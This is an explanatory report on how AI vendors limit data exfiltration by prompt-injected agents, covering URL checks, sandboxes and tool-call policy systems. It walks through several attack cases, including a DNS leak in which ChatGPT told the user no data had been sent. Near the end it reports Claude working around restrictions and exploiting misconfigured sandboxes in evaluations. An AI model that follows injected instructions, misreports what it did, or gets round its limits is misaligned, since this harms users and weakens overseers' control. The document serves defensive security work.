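OpenAI took about three years to reach its current method. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls reporting in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data without the user clicking anything. OpenAI had no reward program for such reports at the time and, by Rehberger's account, showed little interest in fixing the leak. Microsoft blocked the same leak in Bing Chat in May 2023.

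In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe but did not explain how it judged an address. Rehberger worked out parts of the method, found ways around the check and presented some of them at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. The check was also missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025 and explained the method in January 2026.

The method asks whether an exact address was already public, whatever the reputation of the site. OpenAI describes these steps:

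1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for the same address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent loads the page or image.
4. If it finds none, the system treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning before anything loads.

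The first step must keep the crawler separate from conversations. Because the crawler visits only public pages, an address in its index is unlikely to contain a secret from a private conversation. If it also collected addresses from conversations, an address containing somebody's order number could enter the index and later pass the check.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the agent can read the order confirmation in the user's mailbox. The agent looks up the shop's public page on delivery times. The crawler recorded the page's address weeks ago, so the page loads without a warning.

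The agent then reads a page on which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send the order number to the stranger's server. The agent obeys and composes an address that includes the number. The crawler may well have recorded the stranger's home page, but it has never seen this longer address, so the check finds no match and the request doesn't go out automatically. The check didn't have to recognize the number as private or the instruction as hostile. Disguising the number wouldn't have helped either, since the resulting address still wouldn't be in the index.

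The same rule also blocks harmless pages. The shop's tracking page for this parcel probably has an address that no crawler has seen, so the agent can't open it automatically. A news article published a few minutes ago may fail for the same reason. As Rehberger understands it, the user can get around this by pasting the address into the chat, and ChatGPT will then accept it for the rest of that session.

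When the agent has no alternative page, the user decides whether to open the address. A warning shows the address and explains that opening it may share information from the conversation with another site. A user who sees an order number in the address may well stop, but a disguised number would look like the meaningless characters in many ordinary addresses. OpenAI's worry about people clicking through warnings applies here too, and its post doesn't report how often the warning appears or how often users ignore it.

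OpenAI claims only that the check keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The page that loads may still contain false information or further instructions for the agent.

### What the choice of page reveals

Fetching a public address can still leak information, because the attacker learns that the agent chose it. Rehberger described this weakness in 2023, and Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the paper accompanying its January post. Anyone with a large website already has many addresses in the index, and injected instructions can make the agent encode private data in which of them it fetches, as CamoLeak did with GitHub's signed image addresses.

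The check reduces how much an attacker can steal. If the attacker has *n* indexed addresses, one fetch can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits through the choice of page, and *k* fetches can reveal at most *k* log₂ *n*. With 1,000 addresses, that is about 10 bits per fetch. A seven-digit order number contains about 23 bits, so three fetches could reveal it. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 1,600 fetches. Without the check, a few requests could carry the whole page. The index therefore protects documents much better than it protects short secrets such as passwords and account numbers.

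Rehberger also suggests that OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the agent requests it again, or stop the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker's server would receive fewer repeated requests. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

These additions would help most against an attacker with few addresses. If an attacker had 50 addresses and the agent could fetch each only once, the attacker could learn at most about 215 bits, or roughly 27 characters, from which pages the agent fetched and in what order. An attacker with 1,000 addresses could still obtain the order number in three fetches without repeating an address. Rehberger expects that attackers could use thousands of addresses and accepts that some leakage would remain. A cap on the total number of fetches would limit both attackers, though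 it would also cut short a legitimate research task.

Rehberger calls the method a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex but doesn't solve the problem. Some teams at OpenAI may still not use it, because a developer adding a new feature may not know the check exists. A good check can be missing from part of a product, as had already happened with the Mac and iPhone apps.

### Where Claude may get an address

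Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* said in mid-2026 that Claude could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, from earlier searches and fetched pages, or from tools that the developer's own software runs. Claude could not fetch an address it had made up, or one that came from Anthropic's code-running tools, where a program could otherwise assemble an address for the model.

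This rule also stops the theft in the parcel example. The address with the order number does not appear in the conversation until Claude composes it, so the tool does not fetch it. Unlike OpenAI's method, the rule does not require an index of the web, and a small company could apply it to its own agent. It also lets Claude open a private tracking page if the user supplies the address.

When the tool appeared in September 2025, it accepted addresses from the user and from the results of earlier searches and fetches. Willison (2025) had hoped that it would accept only those from the user, and was somewhat disappointed. The wider rule was a weakness because an attacker can write the links on a fetched page.

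In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to exploit this in Claude's ordinary chat product, which can draw on memories of a user's past conversations. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages and whose text persuaded Claude to choose links according to what it knew about the user. Claude never wrote an address itself, so the rule allowed every fetch. Paul recovered the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude chose.

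An attacker can learn the user's data through addresses the model did not write by supplying many of them and letting the model choose. Anthropic had assumed that such addresses could not reveal the data, which is true of a single fixed address on its own. The leak was easier to exploit than the one in OpenAI's method because Paul's site could create new links as needed, without waiting for a crawler to record them.

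Anthropic fixed the gap by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages. It paid Paul no reward, saying that its staff had already identified the problem. The fix also limits ordinary browsing. If a user gives Claude the contents page of an online manual, Claude can no longer open a chapter from there unless the chapter also appears in a search or the user pastes its address.

| Where the address came from | OpenAI's index check | Anthropic's rule |
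|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Allowed, as Rehberger understands it | Allowed |
| The model composed it | Unverified, unless it matches a public address | Refused |
| A search returned it | Allowed if the index contains it | Allowed |
| A fetched page linked to it | Allowed if the index contains it | Allowed before the 2026 repair, refused since |

Neither check is clearly stricter. OpenAI's lets an agent follow links across the established web but is more restrictive with new or private pages. Anthropic's accepts new pages more readily, but since the repair it has kept the agent from exploring a site. Both still let the agent choose among some addresses, so some data can leak. Since the repair, an attacker exploiting that choice in Claude would have to get suitable pages into its search results, which is harder than putting links on a page.

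Anthropic advised developers not to rely on the rule alone. Its guide recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, which rules out the email assistant. Developers worried about data theft could turn the tool off, restrict it to domains they knew to be safe, or limit the number of fetches per request. The last option limits how much the choice of pages can reveal, but the tool had no limit on fetches by default.

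### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that removes live browsing. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organizations on OpenAI's enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. In the announcement, OpenAI says the setting is meant for a small group with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most people don't need it.

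In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from a cache of copies that OpenAI already holds, and browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. If the agent in the parcel example puts the order number in an address, the stranger's server receives no request. The same is true if the agent opens one of the stranger's public pages, because it reads OpenAI's copy. For browsing, the cache therefore prevents the leak that the index check still allows.

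Limiting outside connections makes ChatGPT considerably less useful, because many of its most useful features depend on them. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the following restrictions for the setting.

| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so search results may be old, incomplete or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
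| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but users can upload them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |

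The user with the parcel could still learn the shop's usual delivery times from a cached page, but not where the parcel is today. Personal users can switch the setting off for a single chat, which makes the setting less inconvenient. But they then have to judge which chats are safe, and injected text often arrives in documents that look ordinary.

Connected apps are the largest exception for organizations. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in administrator-managed workspaces, because some companies depend on them. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only apps they trust, and to avoid actions that change something unless they are confident an attacker cannot see the result. For example, an app that adds a comment to a shared document could deliver data to an attacker who can read the document, much as a hostile script can post stolen data as a comment on a newspaper's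 site.

The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the option that turns on internet access and explains the danger to the user, but the label doesn't block anything.

OpenAI warns on its help page that data theft may still be possible in Lockdown Mode through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and undiscovered techniques. Hostile instructions can also still enter the conversation through a cached page or an uploaded file and make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

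When the setting reached personal accounts, Willison (2026) approved of it because it places a deterministic limit on how the agent can send data out and does not rely on a second model that an attacker might also manipulate. But Willison also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features, which partly supports this conclusion. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, defended the setting's limited audience, arguing that losing features is worthwhile only for people at elevated risk.

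### Features outside the restriction

A restriction on browsing protects data only if no other part of the product can reach the network. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that the security company Check Point had bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's web page preview, which could open a window that the restrictions did not cover. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September.

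A setting in Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, failed because of a similar assumption. Administrators could turn off web search for their whole organization, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that Rovo could still open addresses with a separate tool. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that the setting stopped Rovo from contacting the web. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, also found that Rovo did not check, as Anthropic's rule does, whether the agent had composed an address itself.

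PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem in May 2026 and published its findings on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed it. Atlassian had fixed a different Rovo flaw on 8 July. Varonis also described that flaw, which let one click on a link start the theft. Neither report gives evidence that criminals used these techniques. The Hacker News advised organizations not to treat the web-search setting as a complete boundary, and to restrict which groups can use Rovo and which data it can reach.

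## Network allowlists around the machine an agent works on

A coding agent can reach the network without its browsing tool. Suppose a developer at the newspaper asks an agent to fix the page that failed to escape comments. The agent edits files, installs a software package and runs the site's tests. The installer makes its own web requests, and programs in the package may too. Checks on the addresses the browsing tool fetches don't cover these requests.

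The agent's software can inspect a command before running it, but the text doesn't show everything the command will do. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the NVIDIA red team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, points out that once a command starts another program, the agent's software can neither see nor control what that program does. The red team therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because it can restrict every program in the sandbox, however the program started.

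Network allowlists also work when the model detects nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a hostile prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions but also told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for injected text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound traffic would have stopped the theft.

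### One request through a sandbox

A sandbox restricts which files and network destinations a program can reach. In a default-deny sandbox, the program can reach only the destinations that someone has approved.

According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, when the agent runs the installer in the sandbox, the operating system starts it with no direct route to the network. On Linux, the installer gets a private network that connects to nothing else. On a Mac, the system by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, which Claude Code runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Claude Code passes the proxy's address to the installer through standard settings that most download tools read.

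The installer asks the proxy to connect it to packages.example, the site that distributes the package. The proxy compares that name with the developer's lists:

- If the host is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its numeric address and opens the connection. It refuses if the name leads only to the developer's own machine or to certain internal services, which an outsider should not be able to reach through an approved name.
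- If the host is on the list of denied domains, the proxy refuses.
- If the host is on neither list, the installer waits while Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse, allow the host for the rest of the session or allow it permanently. In auto mode a classifier reviews the host instead. A stricter setting makes the proxy refuse all unlisted hosts without asking.

Suppose the package contains a hidden program that copies the developer's files and tries to send them to a stranger's server. The program inherits the installer's restrictions. If it uses the proxy, the developer sees a prompt about an unfamiliar host, and if it tries to connect directly, it fails because it has no route.

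The missing route also breaks some legitimate programs. Most database clients ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to a host on the allowlist. The developer can exempt such a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with all of the developer's access. Web developers had a similar choice when CSP blocked their inline scripts, and most of the policies they wrote allowed all inline scripts.

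### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

If the proxy ran inside the sandbox, a hostile program could shut it down or add a destination to its list. The proxy described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, therefore runs outside it and also handles the questions to the user.

The sandbox's settings need the same protection, because a coding agent edits files and some of those settings are files in the project folder. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings files and several other files that the computer or the agent runs automatically, and the developer cannot exempt any of them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes its settings folder read-only. NVIDIA's red team wants agents to be unable to change such files even with the user's approval, so that a person has to edit them by hand.

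A hostile settings file can also arrive with the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command an attacker had put there. Anthropic had assumed files on the user's machine were safe to read early. It fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading a project's settings.

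File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with free network access can send out any password it can read. An agent that can write anywhere can add a command to a file that the computer runs at startup. That command will later run outside the sandbox, where the allowlist doesn't apply.

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a few others, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Unless the developer blocks access to those files, the network allowlist is their main protection.

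Keeping secrets out of the sandbox altogether is safer. Codex's cloud service removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can give programs a placeholder instead of a password. The proxy substitutes the real password only on requests to approved hosts, so a stolen placeholder would be useless elsewhere.

### Defaults in three products

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex on a developer's own machine, and its *Agent internet access* covers the cloud version. GitHub documents a firewall for its Copilot cloud agent, which works on a project on GitHub's servers and submits its changes for review. The defaults differ considerably among the three.

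| Product | Where commands run | Default limit on network traffic | Outside sites allowed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer's machine | None until the developer turns the sandbox on, though the agent may have to ask before running a command | None once the sandbox is on |
| Codex, local | The developer's machine | Network off | None |
| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's containers | Network off once setup has finished | None |
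| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers | Firewall on | Sites that supply software packages, system updates, certificates and browsers |

Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty allowlist, but it protects only developers who switch it on. On Windows, it works only inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A company can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

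Codex is stricter at first, but a developer who needs access to a single site can easily open all of them by mistake. Turning on network access for local commands lets them reach any site unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy feature.

In the cloud, Codex gives setup scripts full internet access to install software, then cuts the connection before the agent starts. A developer who wants the agent online can start with an empty allowlist or the "Common dependencies" preset. The preset contains 71 domains, including GitHub, GitLab and Google, where strangers can also have accounts.

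GitHub's firewall suits an agent that works unattended because it blocks requests without prompting anyone. It adds a warning to the proposed code change with the blocked address and the command that made the request, so the reviewer can see what the agent tried to do.

### Limits on the type of request

Codex's cloud version can also restrict what a program does at an approved site. Each web request uses a method, such as GET, which fetches a page or file, or POST, which usually sends data, such as a completed form or an upload. The developer can permit only GET and two related methods, HEAD and OPTIONS, and Codex then blocks POST and other methods that send or change data.

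This would make the preset list considerably safer, because a hostile program could no longer upload the newspaper's code to a stranger's GitHub account in the usual way. Some data could still leak, since a GET request can carry it in the URL.

A proxy can enforce this kind of limit only if it can read the request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read little beyond the host name. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the local version of Codex turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy connection, in its read-only mode because the proxy can't inspect an encrypted SOCKS5 tunnel to tell whether a program is reading or sending.

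Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name by default. GitHub's firewall accepts rules for a whole domain or for a single folder on a site, so the newspaper could allow its own folder on a shared package server and block everyone else's.

### Gaps the vendors admit

All three vendors warn that their limits are incomplete. Anthropic and GitHub say their network limits cover commands the agent runs but not MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to outside tools. The limits also don't cover Claude Code's own web tools or GitHub's setup steps. NVIDIA's red team recommends sandboxing the whole programming environment and everything it starts. Anthropic offers a similar option of running Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

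Anthropic also warns that its proxy relies on the host name a program supplies. Because the proxy doesn't inspect the encrypted connection, a hostile program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one. A company can substitute a proxy that decrypts and checks the traffic, but it then has to maintain that proxy, and Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to its traffic.

Codex checks that an approved domain name doesn't resolve to a private address, but whoever controls the domain can point it to a different address after the check. OpenAI warns that the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises anyone who expects hostile DNS servers to add controls at a lower level of the network.

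GitHub gives the broadest warning. It says sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and customers should not treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution.

Some of these weaknesses have appeared in practice. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan described two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, and that Anthropic patched at least one of them without announcing it.

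### Name lookups from ChatGPT's code runner

ChatGPT can run code in a container on OpenAI's servers, for example to analyze a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked the container from connecting to the internet, but programs inside could still look up names in DNS. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows that these lookups could carry a conversation's contents to an attacker.

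The researchers built a customized version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, and the user saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not. The attacker could also use the same route to send commands to the container.

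OpenAI had wrongly classed name lookups as an internal service, which also weakened the model's own defenses. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if the container were sealed, so it did not treat the lookups as data transfers it should resist.

Check Point Research reported the flaw to OpenAI, which had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Van Acker and colleagues had documented the same gap in browsers ten years earlier.

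NVIDIA's red team recommends that sandboxes send lookups only to trusted DNS servers. That may not be enough, because in this case legitimate DNS servers passed the data along. Claude Code's proxy does better by looking up a name only after it has passed the allowlist.

### Uploads from Claude's code environment

Claude's chat product also runs code in a sandbox. In October 2025 its default network setting was called "Package managers only", and its short allowlist included Anthropic's API, which developers use to send requests and files to Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger used that entry to get data out. Injected instructions could make Claude save a user's private conversation as a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

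This was self-exfiltration. Like a website's allowlist, Anthropic's failed because the attacker could also have an account with the approved service. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and within an hour the report was closed as a model safety issue outside the scope of Anthropic's security program. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic reversed this position after Rehberger published. On 30 October, the company confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed a process error. Its documentation at the time told users to watch what Claude was doing and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

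The weakness then appeared in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. In January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor had extracted a user's files through the same approved service.

Anthropic fixed Cowork using the principle Rehberger had suggested. A new proxy inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those with the current session's credentials, so it rejects uploads to someone else's account. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, which closes the kind of route EchoLeak and SearchLeak used.

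This proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The location is a compromise, since an attacker who took full control of the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, though the limits enforced from outside the machine would remain.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent, and anyone who hijacks it, every function the domain offers. The company also observed that the widely used isolation software in its products had held up, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed.

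### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

An alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code originally did this for every command, file change and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, and NVIDIA's red team warns of the same habit.

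After Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. The more secure design was also more convenient, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary and needed permission only to cross it. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

The remaining prompts matter more, since approving one may let the agent past the boundary. NVIDIA's red team wants a fresh approval every time an agent asks to break an isolation rule, because an attacker can exploit a permission the user gave earlier for a good reason. Claude Code and Codex are more lenient. Claude Code can save an approved host permanently, and Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session.

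The red team's rule would bring back many of the prompts the sandbox removed, unless the allowlist already covered routine work. A remembered approval adds little risk beyond that of an allowlist entry for a package site the developer uses every day, but it is more dangerous for a site that accepts uploads from anyone.

Vendors have also begun to let models answer some approval prompts. OpenAI (2026) says that its staff run Codex with lists of expected and forbidden destinations, and that unfamiliar domains need approval. A second agent reviews requests to cross the boundary and can approve those it judges low-risk, so employees are interrupted less often.

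Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of agent actions that go beyond what the user wanted. A tired user might do worse, but a 17% miss rate is far too high for the classifier to be the only protection. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

### Agents that look for another route

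Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

When a connection is blocked, an agent can read the refusal and work out a new approach during the same task, whereas a script injected into a web page can try only the alternatives its author wrote in advance. The agent may do this without any attacker, because the restriction stands between it and the result the user asked for. Claude Code tells the agent which host the proxy blocked, which helps it find an approved source for the same package but also shows it what it has to get around.

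An agent doing ordinary work can therefore find gaps in its limits that, on a website, only an attacker would look for. Anthropic expects this to matter more as models improve because, although more capable models make fewer mistakes, they are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

A boundary can still hold against such an agent if developers set it up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a search of recent internal evaluations for signs of escape. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that staff had made several mistakes configuring sandboxes and that models had exploited them, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe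 or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

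## Limits on which tools an agent may use and with what data

A network allowlist controls which servers an agent can reach, but not what the agent does there. Suppose the email assistant can contact only the user's mail provider and bank. An injected instruction can still make it delete a year of correspondence, pay a stranger from the user's account or send a colleague a link to a fake login page. All of this traffic goes to approved servers, and deleting mail or making a payment harms the user without leaking any data.

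The agent must make a tool call for each of these actions. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email, and ordinary code can inspect both before the call runs. Developers can use that code to limit which tools the agent may call, which arguments it may pass, or where the data in those arguments may come from.

Most tests of such limits use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The original version pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker, to make 629 security tests. Task success is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and attack success is the share of security tests in which it carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark checks both with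 ordinary code, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

### Choosing the tools before reading anything

The simplest limit is a tool filter. The model chooses the tools it needs from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text, and the agent's software removes the rest. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the model keeps only the tool for reading mail. An injected instruction in one of those emails can still lead the model to try to forward a bank statement, but the model has no tool for sending mail.

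Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that this filter cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Without a defense, their attack had worked in up to 47.7% of cases. The filter helped because many of the user's tasks only required reading, while the attacker's goal required changing or sending something. That reason still applies, although both figures are dated because the model is old and the attack was a fixed text.

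The filter fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the tests. If the user asks the agent to summarize the mail and send the summary to the user's sister, the agent has to keep the sending tool, and the stranger can then have the bank statement sent anywhere. The filter also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance, such as when the user asks it to carry out a to-do list it hasn't read yet. And if one conversation covers several tasks, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a task that makes available the tools the attack needs.

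### Checking each call against a written policy

A tool filter either permits all uses of a tool or forbids them all. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that also checks the arguments. For the summary to the sister, its policy might amount to this:

```
allow read_email
allow send_email when recipient is sister@family.example
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. If the stranger's message leads the agent to try to send the bank statement to another address, the recipient doesn't match the rule, so ordinary code blocks the call and returns an error. The agent can then continue with the summary.

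These rules differ for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, which the attacker can't influence. Some tasks need more permissions later. For example, a user might ask the agent to send their latest bank statement to their accountant, whose new address is in this morning's mail. No policy can name the address until the agent has read the mail, so Progent lets the model propose changes as information arrives.

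Those proposals are risky because the model may already have read the stranger's message. Progent therefore compares the set of calls the new policy would allow, A(P′), with the set the old one allowed, A(P). If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If the new policy would allow any extra call, the change needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, so persuasive wording in an email can't affect the result.

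In the accountant example, the stranger might pose as the accountant and supply a different address. The model then proposes a rule that allows mail to this address, the solver detects that the rule adds a permission, and the user receives a request for approval. Progent guarantees that the agent can't gain the permission silently, but the user still has to notice that the address is wrong.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task success stayed close to its level without the defense. They automatically approved every request for extra permissions to imitate a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing in that test, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well a model writes policies. The first policy, without later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies,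 but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject an attacker's address. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, few enough that a user might read the requests.

### CaMeL's planner and quarantined reader

Progent still lets one model read the stranger's message and decide what to do next. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates these jobs. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it developed from his 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model with tools never saw untrusted text and a quarantined model without tools read it. The DeepMind team found that if the privileged model asked for an address from the mail, the stranger could make the quarantined model return the wrong one, and the privileged model would use it without checking it.

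CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. It would handle the request to send the accountant a bank statement as follows:

1. The planner, a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the morning's mail, extracts the accountant's address, fetches the bank statement and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When it fetches the mail, it tags the text with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
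3. The program gives the mail to the quarantined reader, a second language model with no tools, and asks for an email address. The stranger's message fools the reader, which returns the stranger's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner. It tags the address as untrusted, because it came from the mail.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. The recipient is untrusted and isn't among the addresses the user has approved, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

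The stranger could change the address but could not add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before any model read the mail. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a system built on CaMeL, explains that each policy is a small function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

This policy also blocks the accountant's real new address, since that came from an email too. CaMeL can detect that a stranger could have supplied the recipient's address, but not which of the two messages is legitimate, so the user has to approve the address or add it to a list of trusted contacts.

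### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from, but its planner works one step at a time and can look at results as it goes. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

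When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. If the user and the sister may read one message, and the user and the bank may read another, then only the user may read a summary of both:

{user, sister} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}

FIDES can enforce two rules with these labels. The integrity rule allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it, so a stranger's message can't start a payment. The confidentiality rule allows data to go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data. This stops the summary of both messages from going to the sister, even if the model tries to send it by mistake and there is no attack.

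FIDES stores untrusted text, such as the stranger's message, in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the message itself entered the planner's context, every later decision would count as untrusted, and the agent could do little more. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. To find out whether an email requests a meeting, it can have the quarantined model return yes or no. That answer carries one bit, so the stranger can make it wrong but can't use it to deliver an instruction. A developer may decide a one-bit answer is safe enough to act on.

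FIDES controls where data goes, but its guarantee deliberately does not cover what an attacker may learn by watching which tools the agent calls. CamoLeak took data out of GitHub Copilot in a similar way, through the assistant's choice of images. According to Costa and colleagues, blocking such leaks completely would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after it had read private data.

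### Harm within permitted actions

None of these designs guarantees an accurate summary. Suppose the user asks CaMeL only to summarize the morning's email. The planner writes a program that fetches the mail, passes it to the quarantined reader and displays the result. An email from a stranger contains an instruction to report that nothing important has arrived. The quarantined reader follows it, and the user misses an overdue bill. The interpreter does not intervene, because the program ran as planned and made no forbidden call.

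Costa and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A developer could require the summary to use only trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't summarize mail from strangers. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks on an agent's text from Progent's scope.

FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body of the message, because otherwise the agent could never forward anything. An attacker can therefore insert text into a message sent in the user's name. For example, if injected text makes a summary false and the user has asked the assistant to send that summary to their sister, she receives the false version.

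An attacker can also influence a choice that the user has delegated to the agent. If the user asks for a good hotel in London, a hotel can plant text in its own listing that persuades the agent to choose it. Booking that hotel is the kind of action the user authorized. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests, arguing that someone who controls the listing could change the facts in it and fool a human as well. That is reasonable given Progent's purpose, but the 1.0% figure doesn't cover this kind of harm.

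### What the protection costs

In the tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. A tool filter reduced that to 20, and FIDES with its rules on reduced it to zero. The researchers labeled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use. A company labeling its own data wouldn't know in advance where an attack would come from, so it would have to label more data as untrusted or accept some risk.

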